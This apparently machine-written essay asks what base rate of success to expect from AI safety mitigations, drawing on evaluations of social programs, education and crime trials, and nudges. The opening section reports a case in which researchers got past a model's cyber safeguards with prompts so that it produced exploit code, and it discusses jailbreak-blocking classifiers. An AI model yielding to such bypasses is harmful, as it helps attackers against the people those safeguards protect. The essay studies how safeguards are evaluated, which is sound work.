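# What Base Rate of Success to Expect from Proposed AI Safety Mitigations

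## What would it mean for an AI safety mitigation to succeed?

An AI safety mitigation is a measure meant to reduce a risk from an AI system, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with malware or a rule that only vetted laboratories may use a model's full knowledge of biology. Developers have proposed hundreds of these measures and rely on many of them every day, often before anyone has rigorously tested whether they work. How much confidence an untested measure deserves depends on the track record of similar measures and on what "work" means, because some definitions are far harder to meet than others.

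A case from 2026 shows the difficulty. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a very capable model with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Within days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around these safeguards. With the right prompts, the model pointed out software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and stops the model from answering requests that look dangerous. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Government testers tried the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June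 30.

The 99% is a good result, but it was not enough to estimate how likely the new classifier was to work in use, because it concerns only one technique, which the people who trained the classifier knew about and targeted. Attackers can look for other techniques, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such bypasses, or "jailbreaks". Every model that Anthropic tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit code. Blocking this technique, however reliably, may therefore have prevented almost no harm, because an attacker whom the classifier stopped could have used a weaker model.

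Five months later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. His reason, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), was that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The June test may still have been right, since a classifier can be good enough for one model but not for the next.

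### The main families of mitigation

Classifiers are filters that run separately from the model, read its inputs and outputs, and block what looks harmful. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. With data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from the text before the model trains on it, in the hope that the model never picks up the knowledge. Access rules determine who may use which abilities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives a reason for having them: research on a treatment sometimes requires scientists to make the compounds that cause the disease, so the content of a request may not reveal whether it comes from a doctor or a poisoner.

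Training against deception is meant to remove a model's tendency to mislead its users or developers about what it is doing. Organizational rules bind the company's staff and specify which tests must come before a release, who must approve it, and what result would stop it.

Other papers classify mitigations differently. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, counts evaluation before release as an intervention, though a test lowers risk only if somebody acts on the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts measures by whether they act on the data, the model, the surrounding system or the wider world, and treats that order as a guide to their effectiveness. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers prefer removing a hazard from the design to putting a guard around it, and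 prefer a guard to a warning label. The analogy is sensible, but the effects of data filtering or a classifier still need to be measured.

Developers usually stack several families of mitigations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, for instance, combines training for good behavior with sealed test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Stacking is prudent because any one layer will sometimes fail, but it makes it harder to tell whether a particular layer succeeds. If refusal training and a classifier would each have stopped the same request, removing either one would not change the outcome, so a developer who looks only at the outcome cannot tell which one stopped the request.

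### Measuring an effect

A randomized trial is the cleanest way to find out what a measure does. Chance decides who or what receives the measure, so the groups differ only in whether they received it. For example, a developer could give a new classifier to a random half of all accounts, leave the other half with the old one, and count the harmful answers in each group.

The difference between the groups is the effect size. For example, *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training cut its misaligned behavior (behavior at odds with what its developers intend) from 45% to 9%, a fall of 36 percentage points, or four fifths. When the outcome is a score, researchers often express the effect size in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread. If a tutoring program adds 5 points on an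 exam whose scores have a standard deviation of 50, its effect size is 0.1 standard deviations, which is small.

A trial has a null result when it finds no statistically significant effect, meaning no difference larger than chance would readily produce. This does not prove that the effect is zero. Suppose that 1% of risky conversations end in a harmful answer and that a new classifier cuts this to 0.5%. With 1,000 conversations in each group, the developer should expect about ten harmful answers without the classifier and five with it, a gap that chance could easily produce. At the usual 5% threshold, such a trial would find a significant effect only about a quarter of the time, so it would most likely end in a null result even though the classifier halves the rate of harmful answers. With 5,000 conversations in each group, the chance of finding a significant effect rises to about 83%. This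 chance of detecting a real effect of a given size is called the trial's statistical power.

Much of the published evidence on AI safeguards consists of scores on labelled examples. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude judged after each of its responses whether the conversation looked harmful. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. But because the comparison is with another AI system, misuse that both systems miss doesn't lower the score. The method has since uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is perhaps more telling because it comes from real use, though it doesn't give a rate.

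*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of measures to protect young people from AI harms, records whether researchers have proposed, built or evaluated each measure. It also distinguishes between scores and harm, separating evaluations that measured a component's accuracy from those that measured protection from harm.

### Three meanings of success

When a developer reports that a mitigation works, the report could mean any of these:

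- The measure has *some effect*: harm falls, by however little.
- It has a *useful effect*: harm falls by enough to matter, given what the measure costs.
- It has a *sufficient effect*: harm falls by enough to carry the safety claim that the developer makes for it, often as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A hypothetical example shows how much these definitions of success can differ. A company finds that one in five attempts to get its chatbot to give instructions for making a toxin succeeds. It adds a filter that cuts this to one in a hundred. The filter has an effect, and the effect is useful, because someone who gives up after three tries now has about a 3% chance of getting the instructions, down from about 49%.

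But the company wants to claim more than that. It wants to tell regulators that even a person who tries a hundred times has less than a 1% chance of success. If each attempt gets through with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.01 and *n* at 100, this comes to about 63%. To support the company's claim, *p* would have to be about 0.0001, which is about a hundredth of the rate that remains after the filter removes 95% of successful attempts.

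Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises the risk above the formula's estimate, but a company can ban accounts that keep trying, which lowers the risk. The company would have to test which effect is larger.

Whether an effect is useful depends on its drawbacks as well as its benefits. Suppose the figures that Zhang and colleagues report held for a service where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million conversations, 100 would be harmful, and the method would flag 78 of them along with roughly 10,000 harmless ones. If a flag only sends a conversation to an inexpensive second check, the method may be worthwhile. If a flag cuts the user off, the service ends roughly 10,000 harmless conversations to stop 78 harmful ones. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff with Fable 5, deliberately setting its classifiers to block many requests that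 were probably benign.

Whether a mitigation's effect is sufficient depends on the claim it has to support, so sufficiency can change even if the mitigation doesn't. The developer can make a weaker claim. For example, the toxin filter would easily support the claim that it stops most casual misuse, and the developer can fairly say so as long as nobody then makes a decision that needs the stronger claim. The demands on a mitigation can also rise, as they did for Anthropic's classifiers once more capable models were ready for release.

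A developer should therefore state what result would be good enough before running the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' plans for handling severe risks, criticizes one plan on this point. The reviewers commended the company for listing ways to assess its safeguards, but noted that it called these assessments only "potential". They wanted the plan to describe what evidence would be enough to show that its safeguards against misalignment met the required threshold. Without that description, a good test score can show that a safeguard has some effect, but not whether the effect is large enough.

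### Why start from a prior?

These problems would matter little if every mitigation went through a powerful trial before anyone relied on it, but the evidence falls far short of that. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) built a public database of mitigations from existing frameworks, and *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) puts the total at 831 measures from 13 frameworks. The classification built on that database draws on published literature, without analyzing real incidents, and doesn't record how mature each measure is. This leaves a long list of mitigations with no count of how many worked. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update on technical safeguards, judges their overall effectiveness uncertain, partly because researchers share few metrics for how safeguards perform in the real world.

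More testing would help, but the worst harms are rare, which makes safeguards against them very hard to test. If a harm occurs in one conversation in a million and a safeguard halves that rate, a randomized trial would need about 47 million conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A large developer has that many conversations, but it would have to deliberately withhold the safeguard from half of those in the trial, which is hard to defend if the harm is a biological weapon. Testers can and do stage attacks instead, but then someone has to judge how closely the staged attacks resemble real ones.

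A developer also can't safely wait to see whether a mitigation fails, because the first clear sign of failure may be the damage itself. When a bioweapon filter fails, usually nothing happens, because hardly anybody is trying to build a bioweapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. An absence of disasters over such a period is little evidence of whether the filters were needed or would have worked.

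People have to judge mitigations on thin evidence, so what they believed beforehand will matter a lot. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence on the particular case. One way to choose a prior is to look up a base rate, the share of comparable past attempts that succeeded. If 10 of 40 earlier classifiers had withstood attacks by outside testers, the base rate would be 25%, a reasonable prior for the next classifier.

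The 40 classifiers are the reference class, the group of past cases used to calculate the base rate, and choosing it takes judgment. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but may contain too few cases to be informative. If only three classifiers of exactly this kind exist and one of them held up, one in three is a very unreliable estimate. A broader class has more cases, but they resemble the new one less. Social programs such as job training are among the broadest classes and the most thoroughly tested. The sociologist Peter Rossi's "iron law", from *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, is that their expected measured effect is zero.

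A developer's claim that its classifier is not average justifies a higher estimate only if the developer can point to some feature that separated past successes from past failures. The claim may be true, but the developers of the 30 classifiers that failed could have said the same. Someone who refuses to choose a prior still assumes a base rate if they read "blocks 99%" and conclude that the classifier will almost certainly work in use. They are assuming that results like this nearly always carry over.

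The base rate also has to use the definition of success that matters for the decision. Suppose that 60% of past measures had some effect, 30% had a useful effect, and 5% had an effect sufficient to support the claims made for them. Someone deciding whether to rely on such a claim should start from 5%. Published trials mostly report whether an effect was statistically significant, which is evidence of some effect but not necessarily a sufficient one. A success rate based on those results is at best an upper limit on the rate that matters to a developer who needs a sufficient effect.

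## How often do rigorously tested social programs work?

Peter Rossi was the leading American expert on evaluating social programs from the 1960s through the 1980s. In *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, which appeared in 1987, he condensed two decades of evaluations into four "laws". He named them after materials of varying durability, to show roughly how robust he thought each one was:

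- *Iron law*: the expected result of any impact assessment of a large social program is zero.
- *Stainless steel law*: the better the design of the assessment, the more likely it is to find zero.
- *Brass law*: the more a program sets out to change individuals, the more likely its impact is to be zero.
- *Zinc law*: "Only those programs that are likely to fail are evaluated."

Rossi meant the iron law as a prior for programs that nobody has evaluated yet. The stainless steel law reflects a flaw in weaker studies. People who sign up for job training would often have found work anyway, and administrators sometimes pick applicants who are already doing well. If a study compares participants with everyone else, its estimate of the program's effect includes that advantage. Random assignment removes the advantage, so the estimated effect shrinks.

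The zinc law is half a joke, but it describes a selection effect that matters for base rates. Officials who are certain that a program works don't pay to test it. Rossi's example was Social Security, which nobody had rigorously evaluated because sending checks to retired people obviously raises their incomes. The programs that go through trials are therefore mostly doubtful ones, and their success rate may understate the rate for social programs as a whole. It is a better guide for programs whose effects are uncertain.

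Rossi knew of many exceptions to his iron law and called its iron "somewhat spongy". Old-age pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, had dramatically improved older people's lives. Medicaid, the equivalent for the poor, had greatly weakened the link between income and medical care. Births fell where the federal government subsidized family planning clinics. Job training programs generally failed, but they helped women who were returning to work. A review of psychotherapy studies found that patients did a third of a standard deviation better than people without therapy, which is hard to reconcile with the brass law. Rossi also listed a Minneapolis experiment in which a night in custody made violent partners less likely to reoffend, though researchers mostly failed to reproduce this result elsewhere.

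Several of the clearest successes gave people money or medical care directly. Rossi had no doubt that government agencies could calculate and deliver checks, but he was much less sure they could tailor services to individuals on a large scale.

### Three ways to fail

Rossi traced the failures to three sources. First, a program's designers may have the wrong theory of the problem. Many prison programs assumed that crime comes from disordered personalities, but crime rates rise and fall without any matching change in people's personalities, and a democratic government couldn't do much to change them anyway.

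Second, designers who understand the problem may still be wrong about how their program will affect it. In one housing experiment, poor families could get a rent subsidy if they moved to a home that met certain standards. Few moved. The designers had overlooked the cost of moving, and their standards ruled out homes the families found acceptable. In Houston, the police tried to improve their reputation by phoning crime victims to ask how they were doing. Most victims wanted their stolen property back, which the police could do almost nothing about, and the calls did not change their opinion of the police.

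Third, an agency may carry out a sound program badly, or not at all. When Minneapolis and Washington, D.C., stopped treating public drunkenness as a crime, they asked the police to take drunk people to detoxification centers. These trips didn't count toward officers' arrest records, so officers didn't make them.

A program works only if all three steps go right, and that alone can make success rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that designers understand the problem 60% of the time, choose a suitable program 60% of the time, and get an agency to carry it out properly 60% of the time. Only about 22% of their programs would work (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so even competent people can end up with a poor record.

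### Rossi's second thoughts

Sixteen years later, in *The "Iron Law of Evaluation" Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) told a conference that his paper had been a source of "considerable embarrassment". He had relied on a strong impression, formed by reading many evaluations, that most programs didn't work, and had never counted the results. By 2003 he knew of many well-run evaluations that had found worthwhile effects, and he said that the iron and stainless steel laws "cannot be taken seriously as originally stated". He still believed that most evaluations found little or no effect, but he had no figures for that either.

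Rossi also thought that most evaluations were done by agencies and small firms that lacked the money and skill to do them well, and often did them only because a funder insisted. Their findings are very weak evidence, whether favorable or unfavorable. A usable base rate therefore has to come from rigorous trials, with explicit rules for which trials to include and what to count as a success, and several people have since counted successes this way.

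### The counts and their rules

*Randomized Controlled Trials Commissioned by the Institute of Education Sciences Since 2002* (2013) covers trials paid for by the research arm of the US Department of Education. The trials compared 90 interventions, including curricula, teacher training and educational software, with what schools were already doing. Eleven of the 90 (12%) had positive effects. Of the 77 interventions whose trials had no major limitations, such as too few participants or uneven dropout, 7 (9%) had positive effects.

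The reviewers used strict rules to count successes. If a trial measured both teachers' knowledge and pupils' achievement, only achievement counted. If it measured achievement after one year and after two, only the two-year result counted. The effect also had to be statistically significant, and the reviewers dismissed two significant effects, of 0.05 and 0.06 standard deviations, as too weak. Including those two would have brought the number of successes to 13 of 90, or 14%.

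The stricter count excludes 13 interventions with weaker trials, including four of the 11 successes. The success rate was 31% in those trials and 9% in the sounder ones. The stainless steel law predicts a gap like this, but 13 cases are too few to establish the gap.

Whole federal programs have done about as badly. The evaluation site Straight Talk on Evidence lists 13 cases in which the US government commissioned a large randomized trial of an entire program authorized by Congress, not just a pilot. In 11 of them, the program had no significant effect on its main goals, or a small one that faded soon after people left. Both parties championed programs among the 11, including Head Start preschools (Democrats) and abstinence education (Republicans). The Teacher Incentive Fund, a typical case, gave school districts $1.8 billion, largely for performance bonuses. A trial in 138 schools found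 that it raised pupils' scores by about 0.04 standard deviations after four years, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The one clear success was National Guard Youth ChalleNGe, an intensive residential program for high school dropouts aged 16 to 18. Three years on, participants were earning 20% more than the control group. A job training program for poor adults was borderline. It raised earnings by 5% to 10%, but the gain was significant only in some years. The site had also once rated Early Head Start, a program for families with babies and toddlers, as modestly positive, but changed the rating after a later follow-up found that the gains had disappeared by age 10.

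These results are averages over very different local projects. Head Start, for instance, pays for preschools that differ in their hours, teachers and curricula, and some of them probably work. An average effect near zero counts against the program as a whole, but it isn't evidence that every center is useless.

For crime, the best-known count comes from *Half Century of Randomized Experiments on Crime and Justice* (Farrington and Welsh, 2006), which covers 122 trials from 1957 to 2004. Each trial was reported in English, had at least 100 participants and measured offending. The programs ranged from counseling and job training to boot camps. The economist Megan Stevenson tallied the results: 29 of the trials (24%) found a significant effect in the desired direction, and 77 (63%) found an effect of any size in that direction. The share of significant successes was 24% both through 1981 (9 of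 37) and afterward (20 of 85), although Farrington and Welsh describe the later results as "generally more encouraging".

*Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (Stevenson, 2023) describes the 63% of trials that pointed the right way as better than a coin flip, "but not much". Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if none of the programs had any effect, 77 or more of the 122 trials would point the right way less than 1% of the time. But researchers often don't write up trials that find nothing, and that could also produce a figure this high.

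Missing trials are much less of a worry in Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*. They collected 141 trials, with 1.2 million pupils, from a British and an American funder that both publish every result. The effect was above zero in 65% of the trials, significantly positive in 32 (23%), and significantly negative in 4 (3%). If no program had any effect, chance alone would produce three or four significant results in each direction. Chance could therefore explain the negative results but not the 32 positive ones, so some of these programs must have helped.

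The iron law, read literally, is therefore slightly wrong about education. The average effect, weighted toward the more precise trials, was 0.04 standard deviations, enough to lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. That is about a sixth of what pupils gain on a standardized reading test between fifth and sixth grade, so a cheap program that achieved it might be worth the money.

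The two education counts overlap, because the American funder is part of the Institute of Education Sciences. Yet the 2019 study found significant positive effects in 29% of that funder's trials, while the 2013 review counted only 12% of interventions as successes. The sets of trials aren't identical, but much of the gap probably comes from the different criteria for success. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis used one main outcome per trial, chosen at random if there were several, and accepted any significant effect. The 2013 reviewers required an effect that lasted and was large enough to matter.

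### What a null result can show

Most of the null results in these counts are weak evidence that the program failed, because the trials were too imprecise to detect the effects that programs typically have. In the education trials, a typical 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that would fit the data) is 0.24 standard deviations wide. If such a trial estimates an effect of exactly zero, the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.12, so the program could be harmful, useless or three times as effective as the average one.

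The trials' statistical power is correspondingly low. If a program has an effect of 0.06, the simple average across the 141 trials, the median trial has a 17% chance of detecting it. Only nine trials have the 80% chance that researchers usually aim for. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis classed 40% of the trials as uninformative, meaning that the data didn't clearly favor either an effect or no effect. In another 38%, the data favored no effect, mostly by a moderate margin.

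Sims, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental education research*, extended the British series to 2025 and found that trials had not become appreciably more precise. In one of their examples, a trial of a program called Embedding Formative Assessment estimated an effect of 0.10, more than twice the average, but the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.21. Because that interval includes zero, this promising program counts as a failure in a count of significant results. Larger trials would help, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.04 takes nearly 20,000 participants even in the simplest design, and the median trial had about 2,400.

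Stevenson argues that many null results together are informative, even though a single null result means little. If every program had an effect large enough to matter, and each of the 122 crime trials had only a 40% chance of detecting it (half the usual standard), about 49 trials should have found an effect, but only 29 did.

This argument is enough to reject the idea that nearly all the programs work, but not the idea that more than half do. With the same 40% power, 29 significant results would also be expected if 70 of the programs had a worthwhile effect and the other 52 had none. The 70 would produce 28 successes, and the 52 would add about one by chance. If the trials had 80% power, the same 29 results would suggest only about 34 effective programs. Unpublished failures would lower either figure.

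Averaging the effects is more informative than counting the significant ones. The chance errors of separate trials tend to cancel out, so a large number of imprecise trials can give a precise average. For the 141 education trials, the average effect is 0.04, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.05. With an average that low, few of the programs are likely to have had large effects. If one program in five had an effect of 0.20, the other four would have to average zero to bring the mean down to 0.04. The typical effect is therefore small, even though the trials often can't identify which programs work.

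### Is the social world to blame?

The crime trials lead Stevenson to think that social life is full of "stabilizers", forces that push people back to where they would have been without the program. She compares this to pushing an orange up the side of a bowl, where it rolls back down once released. For example, a training course may get a former prisoner a temporary job, but whatever made it hard to find work before is still there when the course ends.

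Many programs rely on what Stevenson calls a "cascade", in which a small initial improvement leads to others that together change a person's life. A job pays for housing, for example, and stable housing makes it easier to stay off drugs. Trials rarely find such effects. A large trial of job programs for recently released prisoners, at four sites, found no increase in regular employment and no significant reduction in key measures of reoffending. Summer jobs for teenagers, one of the few programs to succeed in several cities, reduce involvement with the criminal justice system but don't seem to raise later wages or keep young people in education.

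Stevenson argues against what she calls the engineer's view, the belief that researchers can find out which interventions work and then apply them everywhere. She says that the ideas of stabilizers and cascades only restate her findings in more abstract terms, without explaining them. This limits her argument, because people can use a base rate without knowing its cause, but they need to know the cause to judge whether the rate will hold in another field.

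The magazine Vital City asked about a dozen social scientists to respond to Stevenson, and Conversable Economist's *Pushback on Pessimism about Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) summarizes the responses. Several of the critics accepted that most trials find little effect, but disagreed with Stevenson about why, or about how much it matters.

Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists* offers a different explanation. Reformers have had centuries to work on crime, and even the Romans knew that street lighting might deter criminals. Most of the remedies that work well are already in place, so nobody notices them, and a new program can add only a little. If this is right, the low success rate comes partly from the age of the problem, and a newer problem might still have easy remedies left.

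A trial can also miss a small effect that matters a great deal. Early studies of health insurance, including randomized trials, generally found that it didn't reduce deaths. Two later studies, one of over 4 million people and one of nearly 9 million, found that it did. The effect was small in percentage terms, but it amounted to many thousands of lives a year. However, the researchers could study so many people only because the government had already expanded coverage, unlike in a small trial of a new idea.

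In Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, Aaron Chalfin argues that Stevenson sets the bar too high. He asks why a 5% or 10% improvement shouldn't count, and points to better street lighting and extra policing of high-crime places. Stevenson discusses both and agrees that the extra policing reduces crime slightly, so much of the dispute is about what makes an effect useful.

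Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* objects that Stevenson relies on a 2006 review even though dozens of newer trials have had positive results. But a list of successes can't show that the success rate has risen without a count of the failures. The reply is more persuasive about the value of null and negative results. They helped end Scared Straight, a program that took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime. A review of the trials found that it increased delinquency.

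Another response, Vital City's *It's Hard to Change People*, largely agrees with Stevenson and recommends changing people's surroundings instead. This advice is close to Rossi's brass law and has some support. In trials, street lighting and cleaning up vacant lots reduced crime, though Stevenson notes that nobody yet knows whether these results will replicate. If they do, whether a program targets people or their surroundings would be one of the few features that help predict its success.

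Pyle (2023), in *Knowledge Generation and Uncertainty in an Unpredictable Social World*, asks how much we can learn about untested programs from the record of tested ones. Politics, ethics and budgets restrict trials to fairly small changes, so nobody can randomize the abolition of prisons, for example. Larger reforms might achieve far more, but their supporters have little rigorous evidence. Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig, whom Conversable Economist quotes, call pursuing large reforms on so little evidence the "you only live once" approach to policy.

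Selection may also make the record of small programs look too good. The two education funders chose interventions they considered promising, and Stevenson points out that researchers concentrate on the ideas they expect to work. Ordinary ideas might do worse. The zinc law describes the opposite bias, and no one has measured which is stronger.

### Programs that everyone admired

Programs with excellent reputations can fail rigorous tests, so a funder who backs only those programs may not beat the base rate. Vital City's *When 'Can't Miss' Programs Fail* gives examples. The Camden Coalition manages the care of patients who use the health system most heavily, and Atul Gawande profiled it in *The New Yorker*. Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit new mothers, is at the top of nearly every list of "evidence-based" programs. Later evaluations of the Camden program and of the Partnership's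 expansion in South Carolina found no effect or a negligible one. Some social impact bonds, in which investors finance programs they expect to succeed, also missed their targets in randomized trials.

The implementation of these programs had received plenty of attention, which makes the obvious explanation, poor implementation, less likely. The reply lists several others. The earlier successes may have been flukes that researchers found by looking at many outcomes and reporting the best. Conditions may have changed since the program first worked. Or the program may still work, and the trial may have missed its effect because it had too few participants, measured the wrong outcomes, or compared the program with something similar.

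That last problem affected the Head Start trial. About a third of the children in the control group went to other preschools, so the trial partly compared Head Start with other preschools. This is the right comparison for a government deciding whether to add Head Start to what is already available. It is much weaker evidence of what preschool does for a child who would otherwise stay at home.

We can't estimate the failure rate of admired programs from a few famous disappointments, and it may well be lower than average. But these cases show that a well-regarded program can fail its next trial, even if earlier trials supported it.

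### The rates for some effect and for a useful effect

The counts in the first two rows of the table are evidence about whether a program has some effect, and those in the last two are evidence about whether it has a useful one.

| Source | Trials or programs | Effect in the desired direction | Significant in that direction | Effect judged useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lortie-Forgues and Inglis | 141 education trials | 65% | 23% | – |
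| Farrington and Welsh | 122 crime trials | 63% | 24% | – |
| *Randomized Controlled Trials Commissioned by the Institute of Education Sciences Since 2002* | 90 education interventions | – | – | 12%, or 9% in the sounder trials |
| Straight Talk on Evidence | 13 federal programs | – | – | 8%, or 15% with the borderline case |

The share of significant results underestimates how many programs have *some effect*, because the trials miss most small effects. The share of results above zero, significant or not, lets us estimate a rough minimum for how many programs help. Programs with no effect should produce results above and below zero about equally often, and harmful ones should produce results below zero more often than not. Since 35% of the education trials came out at zero or below, at most about 70% of the programs were useless or harmful, and at least 30% or so helped a little. The true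 share that helped could be well over half if many of the effects are tiny.

About one in ten rigorously tested social programs has a *useful effect*. This figure depends on other people's judgments of which effects are worth having, and those judgments mostly leave out cost. Trials with low statistical power could also have missed some useful effects, but even if the trials missed half of all useful effects, the true rate would be no more than about one in five.

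## Why do effects shrink between a first trial and wide use?

Suppose a company's new filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests in a test but only 70% a year later. The filter may never have blocked more than 70%, and the company got a lucky test result. Or it may really have blocked 90% at first, until attackers changed their methods or an engineer changed a setting. The drop looks the same in both cases, but the right response differs. If the first estimate was too high, the company needed a larger test, and maintenance won't raise the filter to 90%. If the filter became less effective, a larger test would have measured its initial performance more precisely but would not have predicted the decline.

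Social programs have shrunk in both ways, and researchers can sometimes work out how much each contributed.

### Nudges in journals and in government

The best evidence on inflated estimates comes from nudges, small changes such as a reminder or a clearer letter that leave people's options and incentives alone. Many governments have "nudge units" that design and test them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers every trial two of the largest American units had run since 2015. Only 13% of these trials had been written up as papers, so the collection includes failures that normally go unpublished.

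"RCTs to Scale" compared 126 government trials of 241 nudges, with 23.5 million participants, to 26 trials from academic journals, which covered 74 nudges and about 505,000 participants. The government set excluded trials that weren't comparable, such as those that paid people. Every trial measured a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got a vaccination or paid a bill.

In the journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points, from 26.0% without it. In the government trials, the average nudge raised the share by 1.4 points, from 17.3%. A few very strong nudges pull up both averages. The median effect was 4.1 points in the journals and 0.5 points in the government trials.

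The journal trials were also much smaller. Their median nudge went to 484 people, compared with 10,006 for the government trials. With 80% power, the typical journal trial could detect effects of 6.3 percentage points or more, and the typical government trial could detect effects of 0.8 points or more.

Even small trials give a fair average if researchers report all of them, but trials whose results come out low by chance tend to go unpublished. DellaVigna and Linos looked at the strongest result in each journal paper. It passed the threshold for statistical significance by less than one standard error (the typical size of a chance error) in nine papers, and fell short by less than that in only two. The government trials showed no such imbalance. Using a statistical model, they estimated that a trial with no significant result is only a tenth as likely to appear in a journal as a trial with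 at least one. Editors reject some of the missing trials, and researchers never write up others.

When they corrected for selective publication, the average effect in the journals fell from 8.7 points to 3.9. They estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of the gap between the journals' results and the government's, but the standard error is 26 percentage points, so the true share could be well under half or nearly all of it.

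Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. In the journals, 21 of the 74 nudges involved meeting people in person, and these had an average effect of 14.8 points. Only 2 of the 241 government nudges did, because agencies that want to reach a million people send emails. This part of the gap is closer to a real decline, since governments use a cheaper and probably weaker kind of nudge. A lack of academic expertise doesn't seem to be the reason, because government trials with university faculty on the team had an average effect of only 1.0 points.

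### The arithmetic of a lucky result

An estimate has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true effect is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or about 2.8 in total, four estimates in five will be significant, which is 80% power. A trial with 80% power to detect a 6.3-point effect has a standard error of about 2.25 points (6.3 ÷ 2.8), so a positive estimate is significant only if it is above about 4.4 points (1.96 × 2.25).

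Suppose that a nudge's true effect is 1.4 points. A trial of this size that measured the effect perfectly would report a null result, because an estimate has to be at least 4.4 points to be significant. Every significant positive result is therefore at least three times the true effect. About 9% of trials would produce such a result, and their estimates would average about 5.5 points, four times the true effect.

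Suppose 1,000 research teams run this trial. About 90 get a significant positive result, and journals publish all of these. The other 910 have an average estimate of about 1.0 points, and journals publish a tenth of them. A reader who averages the 181 published trials will estimate the nudge's effect at 3.2 points, more than twice the true effect, even though every team reported its trial honestly.

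DellaVigna and Linos ran a more detailed simulation, in which the true effects vary from nudge to nudge as they did in the government trials. It gave these average effects, in percentage points:

| | Journals publish every trial | Journals favor significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Trials as large as the government's | 1.40 | 2.43 |
| Trials as small as the journals' | 1.39 | 3.35 |

Large trials reduce the bias but don't remove it. In the model, 78% of the government trials come from a group with an average effect of 0.35 points, and the rest from a group with an average of about 5. If journals favor significant results, they will publish more of the strong nudges, even if every trial is perfectly accurate. This misleads someone who wants a base rate for the next, untested nudge, but hardly misleads someone who wants to reuse one of the strong nudges, which really are better than average.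 DellaVigna and Linos could not tell how many of the published nudges were good and how many were lucky, because the government units had not repeated the same nudges.

Researchers' choices can inflate results further. Stevenson cites a survey of economists in which 38% admitted to having stopped analyzing their data once they had the result they wanted. By another estimate she cites, nearly 80% of the effects reported in several areas of empirical economics are exaggerated, typically by a factor of two. She expects less exaggeration from randomized trials, because their design leaves researchers fewer choices and their cost makes them harder to abandon.

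### What the forecasters expected

Before publishing their results, DellaVigna and Linos described both sets of trials to researchers and practitioners and asked them to predict the average effects. The median academic predicted 7.0 points for the journal trials, which was close to the actual average, and 4.0 for the government trials, which was nearly three times the actual average. The median across all respondents was also 4 points, according to the working paper of the same title (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020). The median practitioner from a nudge unit predicted 1.95.

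Only 28 practitioners and 66 academics took part, and DellaVigna and Linos recruited them through email lists and Twitter, so the exact figures may be unreliable. But the pattern makes sense. The academics knew the published literature and seem to have assumed that its results would carry over. The practitioners had more direct experience, including with unpublished trials. Among them, 54% had run at least five field experiments, compared with 18% of the academics.

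Optimism may also help explain why the academics' trials were so small. A researcher who expects an effect of 7 points will think 500 people per group is enough. If the true effect is much smaller, the trial will probably either detect no effect and go unpublished, or overestimate the effect and lead another researcher to run another small trial.

DellaVigna and Linos think that 1.4 points probably understates what nudges can do, partly because an agency can test several and keep the best. Agencies often don't do this. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2022) followed up 73 trials in American cities and found that cities adopted the nudge they had tested in only 27% of them. The best predictor of adoption was whether the nudge changed a message that the city was already sending. The strength of the evidence made little difference, and *The illusion of evidence-based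 nudges* (Collins, 2024) reports that cities adopted 25% of the nudges that had appeared to backfire.

### Minneapolis: a large effect in one city

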